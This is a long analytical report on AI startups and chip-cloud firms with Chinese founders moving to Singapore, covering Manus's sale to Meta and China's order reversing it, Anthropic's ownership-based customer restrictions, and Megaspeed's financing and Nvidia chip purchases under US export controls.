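The best candidate is Video Rebirth, which was founded in Singapore and so never had to move there. Liu Wei, who had overseen Tencent's main AI model, started the company in October 2024, with offices in Hong Kong. It trains its own video models, which takes far more computing power than using someone else's. Liu and two colleagues trained the first version in three months, and the company had raised $50 million by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI veteran from Tencent snags funds for year-old rival to OpenAI's Sora*. Bloomberg describes Singapore as a place where Chinese founders can get Nvidia chips for training. Video Rebirth very probably uses some, but Bloomberg does not specify which type, how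 many, or whether the company owns them.

Tabcut has less need for chips of its own because it uses other companies' models. Wu said on the podcast that his company had recently switched to Google's Gemini models and might switch back to OpenAI's. As an example of how fast prices were falling, he said OpenAI services that might have cost $10,000 a month a year earlier now cost $1,000. A company that uses models this way sends each request over the internet to the developer, which processes it on its own chips and charges by usage. The company can therefore use advanced chips without buying any or renting a server.

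Tabcut's computing also includes the training of Topview's own products. Momentum Works' *What Rocket Internet and Prosus can teach Chinese companies expanding globally* recounts Deng saying in Hangzhou that the products had learned from Tabcut's large collection of videos. But training can mean anything from building a large model to adjusting a small one that someone else published. A small job might need only a few chips for a few days, possibly older ones that the controls don't cover.

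Startups of this type normally seem to rely on other companies' models. The Information reports that AI agent startups with Chinese founders run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. One example is the design tool Lovart, whose founder used to work at ByteDance.

The evidence doesn't suggest that small relocated startups are a major route for chips. The large documented purchases are by cloud companies such as Megaspeed. The startups could still have controlled chips despite the lack of documented purchases. Private companies rarely publish their hardware bills, and a small rental from a cloud company would leave little public trace. Until November 2026, such a rental would usually not have needed a US license.

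### Model developers' own rules

A startup that rents models instead of chips mostly avoids the headquarters test, but the model's developer must be willing to serve it. Developers used to restrict access by location. OpenAI's products, for example, are unavailable within China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Such a rule alone does not stop a Chinese-owned company from using the products in Singapore.

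Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an ownership test to its terms in September 2025. The terms already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organization operates. This includes companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. An expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025) called the change the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

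Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when they operate through subsidiaries abroad. Customers could also use Claude to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Subsidiaries of large groups are the most clearly affected, and The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as possible examples.

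For small startups, the result depends on who owns the shares. In the earlier example, three unrelated Chinese funds own 25, 20 and 15 percent of a company run from Singapore. Anthropic would probably add the stakes together and refuse the company as 60 percent Chinese-owned, because its wording refers to ownership by "companies", in the plural. Under the US headquarters test, none of the funds looks like an ultimate parent. Until the rules changed in November 2026, such a company would probably have been able to buy Nvidia's best servers without a license but not to subscribe to Claude.

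The 50 percent clause does not apply to a company wholly owned by two Chinese founders living in Singapore, because no Chinese company owns any part of it. Tabcut might pass for this reason. But Anthropic presents majority ownership as one example of control, so it could still refuse a company it believes China controls in some other way. The older rule about location also applies regardless of ownership, so programmers in a Hangzhou office are not allowed to use Claude there, even if their employer is an acceptable customer in Singapore.

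Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership. A model developer's task is much like a chip seller's, but with many more customers to check.

Access to models also depends on the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export control directive. Ang describes the directive as barring non-US individuals from using Mythos, and warns that Singapore could lose access to the most powerful American models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find all their software that called these models and consider disabling it or switching it to another model. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. A startup that changes models as readily as Wu describes would probably have lost a few days of work, while one that had built its product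 around Fable 5 would have had to wait for it to return.

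## Manus: the move to Singapore and the sale that China reversed

Manus, like Tabcut, builds its product on other companies' models and moved from China to Singapore. The American company Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. Four months later, the Chinese government ordered the buyer and seller to undo the sale, although both were legally foreign companies.

### The company before the move

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, started out in Wuhan around 2015 with a business that made customer-management tools for the messaging app WeChat. In April 2022 Xiao set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Engineers there built the early version of Manus, and in early 2025 Xiao still owned 28 percent of the company, according to a legal history that a Chinese disputes lawyer wrote for Chambers, a publisher of guides to law firms.

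The foreign companies in the group are nearly as old, and they predate Manus. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists the Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, its Cayman parent, and a Hong Kong company with a second Beijing company under it. An account from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) dates the legal restructuring to mid-2025, when control of operations passed from the Beijing company to the Singapore one.

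Butterfly Effect released the AI agent Manus in March 2025. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A user might ask Manus to screen job applications or analyze a stock. It breaks the task down, passes the pieces to different language models and assembles the result. At first users needed an invitation, and people resold invitation codes on a Chinese second-hand site for up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

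### Benchmark's money and the Treasury's questions

In April 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus that reportedly valued the company at about $500 million, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. American technology investors publicly criticized the deal, and the US Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the deal fell under new restrictions on investment in Chinese technology. The restrictions, which took effect in January, require Americans to notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese AI, and Benchmark had not notified it of this one.

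According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), several law firms advised Benchmark that investing in Manus would not advance Chinese AI because Manus was a "wrapper", a product built around existing models. The models came from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and Manus only adjusted some of them. The lawyers also concluded that Manus was not technically based in China. Its parent was in the Cayman Islands, it had employees in four countries, and Western companies ran the servers that held its data.

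The argument about location was weak, since Manus still had about 120 people in China that summer. The argument about technology was stronger, but Semafor points out that much recent progress in AI has come from new ways of using models, which is what agent companies work on. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities".

Whatever the Treasury made of this, its questions gave the company a strong reason to become less Chinese.

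### Leaving Beijing

The founders moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to reporting by The Information summarized in The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. On June 18 one of them, Zhang Tao, told a conference in Singapore that the company now had its headquarters there and offices in Tokyo and California.

The dismissals came in early July. According to zhangxinyue, the company had moved more than 40 core technical employees to Singapore and was offering the rest severance of between N+3 and 2N months' pay, where N is an employee's years of service. It was already hiring AI engineers in Singapore at S$8,000 to S$16,000 a month. The company told Chinese media that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently (TechNode, 2025). A laid-off employee expected no office or business team to remain in China, according to City News Service's *China's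 AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*.

Accounts differ on how many people moved. GMT Eight's *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* (2025) reports that about 40 of 120 employees went to Singapore and the others lost their jobs, while the Chambers history, relying on press reports, says most of the Chinese staff relocated. In December the company reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. If only about 40 of them came from the Chinese offices, the company must have hired some 60 people elsewhere in half a year, which is fast but possible for a company hiring in three countries.

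Manus also gave up its Chinese users. It emptied its account on the social network Weibo, deactivated domestic accounts and blocked visitors with Chinese IP addresses. A week before reports of the block, its website still listed a Chinese version as under development.

The original Beijing company probably still exists, as Zhong Lun says and Morgan Lewis disputes. The newspaper report *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) names Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as the company that announced Manus's new funding in October 2026, and a dissolved company could not have made that announcement.

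### How much did chips matter?

There is some direct evidence that chips were a reason for the move. A source close to Manus told zhangxinyue that the company could not get Nvidia's best chips and that this had slowed its work. Two Chinese-language outlets, including Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reported that the head of research had called American export restrictions a critical factor.

Difficulty getting chips was probably a real nuisance for Manus, but a minor reason to leave. Manus was not training large models and, like Tabcut, left the heaviest computing to the developers of the models it used. It did need chips to adjust models and perhaps to run open ones, but a company could rent chips for that abroad. Ji hinted at the scale in 2024, when he published a series of small reasoning models and valued the lessons from the work at "dozens of H100 GPUs", compared with the tens of thousands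 that a large developer uses.

Access to foreign models mattered more. American developers banned the use of their models in China, which directly threatened Manus because it could not sell its agent without the models behind it. The analyst Shen Meng told zhangxinyue that agent companies are more exposed to such restrictions than companies that develop models. Having a headquarters and engineers in Singapore solved this problem, at least until Anthropic also began to check who owned its customers (as described for Tabcut).

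Manus also had to consider its investors and customers. UTS describes founders who wanted a multibillion-dollar sale or listing and believed they could not get one with a Beijing-based structure that American officials might investigate. The Decoder adds that Manus was targeting the US market, where Chinese connections count against a supplier. The July cuts came about two months after the Treasury's inquiry became public, so money is the most plausible trigger.

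### Meta's purchase

By December 2025, nine months after its release, Manus was earning more than $100 million a year in subscriptions. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) puts it at around $2 billion, and other press estimates go up to $2.5 billion.

Meta planned to build the agent into its consumer and business products, and Manus was to keep operating from Singapore. Manus's early backers included Tencent and the Chinese venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025). The promise suggests that Manus still had some services or operations in China half a year after it had supposedly shut its team there.

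Meta seems to have expected trouble from Washington. Buying out every Chinese owner addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but it made things worse from Beijing's point of view because it put the whole company under American ownership.

### Beijing's review and the founders

On January 8, 2026, ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would assess the deal. It named the laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border mergers.

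In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji, who by then lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarizes. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* adds that they could still travel within the country and that Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help settle the matter. Meta said the transaction had complied with the law.

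The Wall Street Journal described the restriction more mildly, as advice not to leave for the time being rather than a formal ban. That difference would matter in court, but probably not in practice to a founder trying to leave China. On April 2 the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation.

### The order of April 27

The NDRC's one-sentence decision prohibits the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and requires the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gives no reasons and does not mention Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes. The commission acted through its office for the security review of foreign investment. Under Chinese law, companies cannot ask for reconsideration of the office's decisions or sue over them.

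China had never before ordered companies to undo a completed deal under its security review rules of 2021, according to the American law firm O'Melveny. (Some later accounts call the purchase "proposed", but it had closed in December.)

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains why Beijing probably chose a security review over other procedures. Rules on technology exports and data transfers let officials control what crosses the border, but not reverse a change of ownership. A merger review could have reversed it, but that process is slow, and the competition regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning. The security review gave officials wide discretion and did not require them to explain their decision.

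Export rules had another weakness. According to Chambers, the relevant entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers speech and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Manus was a product for foreigners, so officials might have struggled to show that its technology was on the list.

### How China claims authority over a Singapore company

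The order gives no reasons, so lawyers and state media are the only sources for the official theory. That theory starts with China's Foreign Investment Law, which defines foreign investment as investment activity that a foreigner conducts "directly or indirectly" within China. The 2021 security review rules also cover indirect investment. They require the parties to file for review before a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in certain fields, including important information technology and key technologies.

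Zhou (2026), a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a majority stake counts as control, and so does the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, personnel, finances or technology. A full review has three stages and can take 105 business days or longer. If officials find a threat to national security, they can order the parties to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

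Meta plainly gained control of Manus, a Singapore business with a Cayman parent. Beijing counted the purchase as investment within China on the ground that officials may disregard the corporate structure and consider the underlying business. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects the explanations that appeared in state media. A lawyer quoted by state television treated the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one process, in which key people, technology and other assets left the Chinese company until only leftovers remained. On this view, the foreign buyer acquired a Chinese business in two steps, even though the first was a transfer among the founders' own companies.

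Another lawyer, Shen Ziying, who has long worked on security reviews, told a state television affiliate that Manus clearly belonged to the category of key technologies and that Meta and Manus should have filed before the deal. Shen saw risks in the loss of algorithms, the departure of a research team that had worked mainly in China, and the data behind the product. A year earlier, Benchmark's lawyers had described the same product as a wrapper with no important AI of its own, and both descriptions served the interests of the people who gave them. Manus's ability to break down tasks and coordinate models was clearly worth a lot to Meta, but it is hard to see it as a national secret when competitors were building similar agents.

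### Support and doubts among lawyers

Zhou supports the theory and calls its principle "substance over form". Under this principle, a new parent company in Singapore does not change the character of a business whose technology, founders and engineering skills came from China. Zhou compares the Chinese review with that of the American committee that examines foreign investments, which also looks past a deal's formal structure.

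The Chambers article also defends the order, as protection for an industry that gives startups data, cheap engineers and electricity, only for those startups to be sold abroad. But it concedes that the decision does not disclose a complete test of jurisdiction or the exact legal link between Manus's Chinese past and the foreign investment rules. Nobody can tell in advance how much of a connection to China is enough for those rules to apply.

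The author compares the case with TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, also has its parent in the Cayman Islands. The US forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business. That business, however, was in the US and had about 170 million American users. Congress published its reasons for the law, and the Supreme Court heard ByteDance's objections before upholding it. The European Union stretched its authority in a different way in 2001, when it blocked a merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effects on the European market.

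Neither precedent fits Manus well. By the time of the sale, Manus had closed its service to Chinese users, and its staff were in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. China's claim therefore depended on where the product was developed. With no time limit on that claim, a company that left China ten years ago could still count as Chinese.

Officials may have had a simpler legal argument. If the company that Meta bought still owned one of the Beijing companies, Meta indirectly acquired a Chinese enterprise in the ordinary sense of the rules. Officials could then have opened a review without a theory about a "project", though one leftover company would be a slim basis for so large an order. The NDRC did not say whether it relied on this argument, and the published accounts of the group's structure don't show who owned which companies in December 2025.

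China's practical power over the deal was clearer than its legal authority. An order from Beijing does not bind a court in Singapore or California. But two of the three founders, the chief executive and the chief scientist, were in China and reportedly could not leave, and the startup would be of little use to a buyer without them. Washington hardly objected, and Geopolitechs suggests that American officials already disliked the deal.

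### Undoing the deal

O'Melveny compared undoing the sale to unscrambling eggs, since Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, including with its advertising systems. At the start of June, Meta locked Manus employees out of its internal data systems. It also barred its own staff from using Manus for work and told them to move existing projects to Meta's tools, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. The founders were meanwhile trying to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back.

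By July most of Manus's previous investors were discussing buying the company at the same $2 billion valuation as Meta's purchase. 凤凰网科技's *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Tencent expected to become the largest shareholder without gaining control. Benchmark was unlikely to take part. The buyers wanted Manus to stay independent in Singapore and eventually list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

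These terms look generous to the buyers. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reportedly grown to nearly $500 million earlier in 2026, so the price had fallen from about twenty times revenue to about four. But some of that growth came while Meta owned Manus, and the Financial Times's sources doubted the growth would last.

In August, Manus told its users it would delete data that some of them had created since December 29, the day Meta bought the company. Manus explained in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it had to do this to comply with regulations in certain places, which it did not name. Affected users had until the morning of August 23 to save their data with a backup tool. They then lost access for two days, after which they could restore the data to their accounts.

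Users who followed the instructions ended up with their old files at a company that Meta no longer owned. This may be as close as an online service can get to restoring how things were before a sale, but Meta's engineers still have what they learned from working with Manus for five months.

Manus was running independently again by early September under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

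### The October 2026 funding round

On October 8 Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars, reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again. The company had recently released a second version of its agent for users outside China and a personal assistant called Cue.

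It is unclear how much of the money went into the business and how much helped repay Meta. The size of each new owner's stake is not public. The sum is about half of what the founders reportedly sought in June.

The Beijing company's role is unclear. 可's report describes it as Manus's parent, while earlier accounts put a Cayman company at the top. The reporter may have taken the name from the WeChat account that carried the announcement, or the group may have restructured. The July report said that Manus might have to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators before a Hong Kong listing, and Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how China's securities regulator has been tightening its treatment of Chinese businesses that list through offshore parents.

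Manus fails the American headquarters test if the Beijing company is now its ultimate parent. It probably passes if the ultimate parent is still a Cayman company run from Singapore and no Chinese investor has a majority. Anthropic's ownership rule could be the bigger problem, because Claude was one of the models behind the original product and Chinese companies may now together own more than half of Manus.

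### The five ties at three dates

| Tie | Early 2025, before the move | Early 2026, under Meta | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Founders and Chinese investors, joined in April by Benchmark | Meta | Chinese investment firms and Tencent among the main investors; the founders' share is not public |
| Management | Founders in China | Founders based in Singapore, two of them reportedly unable to leave China from March | The same founders, with a Singapore headquarters |
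| Engineers and code | About 120 staff in China | Staff in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco | Probably still mostly outside China |
| Customers | Mainly foreign, with some Chinese users | Foreign only | Foreign; new products aimed at users abroad |
| Hardware | Western-run cloud servers outside China | Western-run servers, with links to Meta's systems | User data in the US and Singapore |

Manus's hardware ties to China were always minor, and the move to Singapore cut its engineering and customer ties. Beijing's order does not seem to have restored them. The July plan kept Manus in Singapore, and there are no reports of engineers returning to China.

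Manus is based in Singapore, but its ownership has become more Chinese. Before the purchase, an American venture firm was a leading investor and an American sat on its board. Most of the company's funding is now Chinese. If it goes public, it will most likely do so in Hong Kong and would have to go through Chinese regulators.

Where the company is managed depends largely on whether its founders are free to travel. If the chief executive had to run it from Beijing, any claim that its headquarters are in Singapore would be weaker. Tencent invited Xiao to be among the first outsiders to test an AI agent inside WeChat, so ties to Chinese business have also survived.

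### Does the case deter other founders?

State media commentaries insisted that China still supports companies that expand abroad. They objected when a company develops a product in China with Chinese resources, moves to Singapore, and is then sold to a foreign giant. Asia Times sums up the position as support for expansion that is not "Singapore washing", a sign that the critics' term has also reached the debate over Chinese policy. One commentary, quoted in Wong's *Is China's Manus block a warning for other AI firms*, urged companies to "go global when ready".

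Some Chinese-founded startups nevertheless dropped plans to move because of the order, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, which also reports that officials began to examine foreign investment in AI more closely. O'Melveny expects the order to discourage foreign purchases of any AI business with Chinese origins, wherever it is now based, and suggests that buyers consider approaching the NDRC before they close a deal.

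The case has mainly made it harder to sell a startup like Manus to an American buyer. Manus survived, kept its Singapore base and its foreign customers, and raised more than $500 million within weeks of regaining its independence. A founder who wants to sell software to Americans and is content with Chinese investors could still choose to move. The outcome is much worse for American venture firms, which make their money when a startup is sold or listed. Morgan Lewis warns them about this risk, and fewer of them may now invest in startups with Chinese founders. Since foreign capital was a main reason to come to Singapore, that would make the move less attractive even to founders who never wanted to sell.

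Personal risk may deter founders more than any legal theory. Xiao and Ji already lived abroad, but the authorities could reach them once they travelled to Beijing. Most Chinese founders have family in China and will eventually have to visit.

Another response is to leave China earlier. If Beijing's claim rests on research done in China, a founder can avoid most of it by starting the company abroad and hiring there, as Liu Wei did with Video Rebirth. HeyGen, an AI video company, began in Shenzhen but cut more of its ties to China than Manus did before its sale. It moved to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors, including IDG and Sequoia China, to sell their shares to American investors. A break like this might satisfy American officials, but Beijing might still object to a sale because the company began in China. HeyGen has not tried to sell itself to a company like Meta.

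Companies are therefore likely to keep moving to Singapore, with fewer mature startups among them and more companies that never had a research team in China. The case matters less for cloud companies whose business is buying chips and renting them out, because they have little Chinese technology for Beijing to protect and China wants the computing power they provide.

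## Megaspeed: owners, money, chips and customers

Megaspeed International buys servers with Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rents them out. Its first big shipments arrived in June 2024, and by the end of 2025 it was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Unlike Manus, it had no technology that Beijing might want to keep, and its main asset was its legal status as a Singapore company. The US government removed that advantage in November 2026 by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

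### How the company left the 7Road group

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It changed its name in March 2023, according to business filings examined by Reuters (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) found that 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. The article is based on corporate and trade records, visits to sites in four countries and more than 30 interviews.

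Before the split, the Singapore arm was close to an empty shell. *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) gives its 2022 assets as $75, a figure taken from Hong Kong media reports on Singapore government records.

Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes an investigation Bloomberg published in December 2025. About five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold the Singapore company to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman better known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later.

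Swiftdata, the shell company, dates from October 2023, the month BIS published the headquarters test. The timing may be a coincidence, since neither Huang's reason for selling nor the price is public. But the sales mattered legally, because a subsidiary of 7Road would have needed a license for every controlled chip, and a company owned by Huang might have had to show that she ran it from outside China. A company with a Singaporean owner looked much safer to a chip seller.

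### Who stands behind Swiftdata?

Swiftdata and Megaspeed list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens. One is Tan (Reuters spells his name Tan Yong Peng, and he also goes by James), who became a director of Swiftdata on October 31, 2023 and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The other is a company secretary whose address Swiftdata shares. New York Times reporters who went to that address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. Small companies often use such addresses, so this means little by itself, though it is stranger for the owner of a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers.

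Tan's business record does not explain how he came to own Megaspeed. He started his first two companies in 1996 and several more later, but most no longer exist, according to Singapore corporate records that The Straits Times checked in October 2025. A relative at his Singapore address told the newspaper that Tan did not live there and was believed to be in China. The New York Times places him in Shanghai, based on business records and his social media account.

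Tan may own Swiftdata for himself or hold it for someone else. The ownership documents name only him, and Singapore's register of nominee shareholders, which could settle the question, is not public.

Much of the speculation about other owners concerns the investors around 7Road. Before she joined Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and had ties to state-backed firms. This was probably Hexi Investment, the private equity firm where she began her career, according to Zhou Zhou's *Alice Huang's Rise* (2026). Its founder, Kang Wei, was a well-known stock strategist. Hexi moved from trading shares into gaming companies, then data centers, and finally computing abroad. A December 2026 headline in the Chinese business magazine Caixin calls the business the computing empire of Kang and Huang. The headline may fairly describe who built the business,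 but it doesn't establish who owns Swiftdata.

Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded that its owner and operator was based outside China, "with no China shareholders". The claim about shareholders matches the filings, but the claim that the operator is based outside China is harder to accept if the only director of both companies lives in Shanghai.

### When did Alice Huang run the company?

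The filings list Huang as managing director for eight months in 2023, until Tan took over in November. But Megaspeed says she has had no role since August 2025, as reported in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

If Megaspeed is right, Huang had some role there for about 21 months after she stopped appearing in its filings. The company made most of its known chip purchases in that period. She also acted as its public face. In June 2024 she introduced Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), to a group of technology executives at a bar in Taipei, and in May 2025 photographers saw the two leaving a business dinner there. She has called herself Megaspeed's chief executive, but she is not listed under that title in the filings.

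There is also some doubt about whether Huang left. In autumn 2025 a human resources manager at the Singapore office told The New York Times that she had stepped down months earlier to attend to other businesses. But a report by the investment firm Culper Research, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, quotes an unnamed employee as saying in 2026 that she was "actually still our boss". A single anonymous employee is weak evidence, and Culper stood to profit from damaging claims because it had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall. Singapore's authorities have said only that Huang played down her role.

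Her connection to Jensen Huang also affects how far Nvidia's assurances can be trusted. He resigned in November 2026 after reports that the two had had a relationship and that she had helped smuggle chips to China. Reuters could not verify the reports, and he returned to his job 11 days later. In December, he told Congress that he had given her no confidential information and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would send them to China.

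### Where the money came from

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Over the next two years it imported about 800 times that amount in Nvidia hardware. Its filings show how abruptly it grew:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $33 million | $3 billion |
| Revenue | None | $294 million |
| Loss after tax | $21,283 | $20 million |

None of the reported cash flows looks large enough to pay for this. Financing brought in $10 million in 2023, and the company spent only $844,555 on investments in 2024. When Bloomberg asked, Megaspeed did not explain where the money came from.

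The best explanation is that customers paid in advance. Culper found that the 2024 accounts list $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits received" from an unnamed payer, and that Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed their parent the same amount. These figures are more reliable than Culper's anonymous interviews because they come from filed accounts and fit the total that Reuters reports. The parent seems to have lent a customer's deposit to its subsidiaries, which used it to buy servers. Most of the parent's $3 billion in assets would then be money that its subsidiaries owed it, and the subsidiaries would own the chips.

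One likely payer is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Corporate records connect it to Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary that imports most of Megaspeed's hardware. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for certain obligations, under an agreement dated June 18, 2024. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Cheong and Liang, who obtained the records, list only specified assets, whereas Culper had earlier described the pledge as covering the entire business.

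Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That total is not revenue, because it includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, among them these:

| Other party | What the entry covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Deposit for 615 computing modules, March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
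| Apex | Deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Apex | Additional computing capacity, due by February 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Apex | Agreement for 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
| Apex | 625 systems in Indonesia | About $340 million |
| Aivres | 249 GB300 Blackwell modules, July 2025 | $804 million |
| Aivres | 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million |
| Aivres | 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million |
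| Aivres | 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million |
| Aivres | 818 H200 servers | About $199 million |

Aivres is a Californian server maker and Megaspeed's main supplier. The H100, like the H200, is older than Blackwell.

Apex's two big deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Megaspeed agreed to pay Aivres about $3.2 million for each of its GB300 modules, or $3.8 million with some additional components. The hardware may not be identical, but Apex seems to have put down roughly the full price of the machines it was going to rent. Apex signed up for 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of H200 servers. Reuters does not connect the two figures, but like the deposits, the match suggests that Megaspeed bought at least some of its servers specifically for Apex.

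Megaspeed seems to have taken much less of the risk that an ordinary cloud company takes when it borrows money and buys servers in the hope of finding customers. If Megaspeed's largest customer put up the money and held a claim on the equipment, that customer was in some ways closer to being the owner than Megaspeed was. This matters legally because a purchase on behalf of a Chinese company can break US rules even where renting to the same company would not.

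Alibaba and Megaspeed did not respond when Reuters asked about the records. Alibaba disputes the US decision to blacklist Apex and denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

### The purchases and the supplier

Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that The New York Times obtained through the data platform ImportGenius. Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia and arrived at a total of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. That total covered about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

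The difference in dates can't explain a gap of $2.6 billion. Speedmatrix had stopped receiving advanced chips by late July 2025, according to the newspaper's trade records, and Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg found that most of the buying happened in six weeks of spring 2025. This was shortly before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licenses for Malaysia, which would have been a good reason to hurry. The lower figure probably misses many of those shipments. Culper's count for Speedmatrix alone, from December 2024 to January 2026, is also $4.6 billion.

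None of the three accounts disputes that Aivres was a major supplier. The New York Times found that most of the chips in its records came from Aivres, and Culper attributes $4 billion of its total to the company. Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems. The corporate database WireScreen lists it as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Culper reports that the Chinese state still owns a third of Aivres.

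Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could nevertheless buy Nvidia's chips freely. It is an American company and is not itself on the list, so the export took place only when it shipped the servers to Malaysia. The trade records name Aivres, an affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese company, as the exporter, so it had its own duty to determine whether Speedmatrix was Chinese under the headquarters test.

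Inspur and Aivres did not reply to either news organization. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

One of the first shipments contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia designed the H800 as a weaker chip for China, and that the US restricted it too in late 2023. Megaspeed's records include a later order for another 166 units. Buyers outside China had little reason to prefer the H800, though the price may have been good.

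### Renting to Chinese customers

Megaspeed is suspected of renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centers abroad and, separately, of shipping chips into China. The evidence for the renting is much stronger.

Megaspeed's servers are mostly in Malaysia, where The New York Times visited data center sites at Sedenak Tech Park and Nusajaya Tech Park in the state of Johor. The internal records include a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity from the Malaysian company YTL, and a proposed deal for another 100 megawatts. Megaspeed also agreed to leases with other companies, including Bridge Data Centres and GDS, and planned to install 85 racks of Blackwell servers in Bangkok.

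Megaspeed's human resources manager told The New York Times that most of the company's clients were Chinese. She had no obvious reason to make this up. Bloomberg names Alibaba as a key customer, and Nanos, Nishball and Patel name it as the primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, a short entry in a guide to cloud companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get access to any of Megaspeed's cloud services for testing. This fits the other evidence, because a company that rents its servers to a few large customers has no need to sell to the public.

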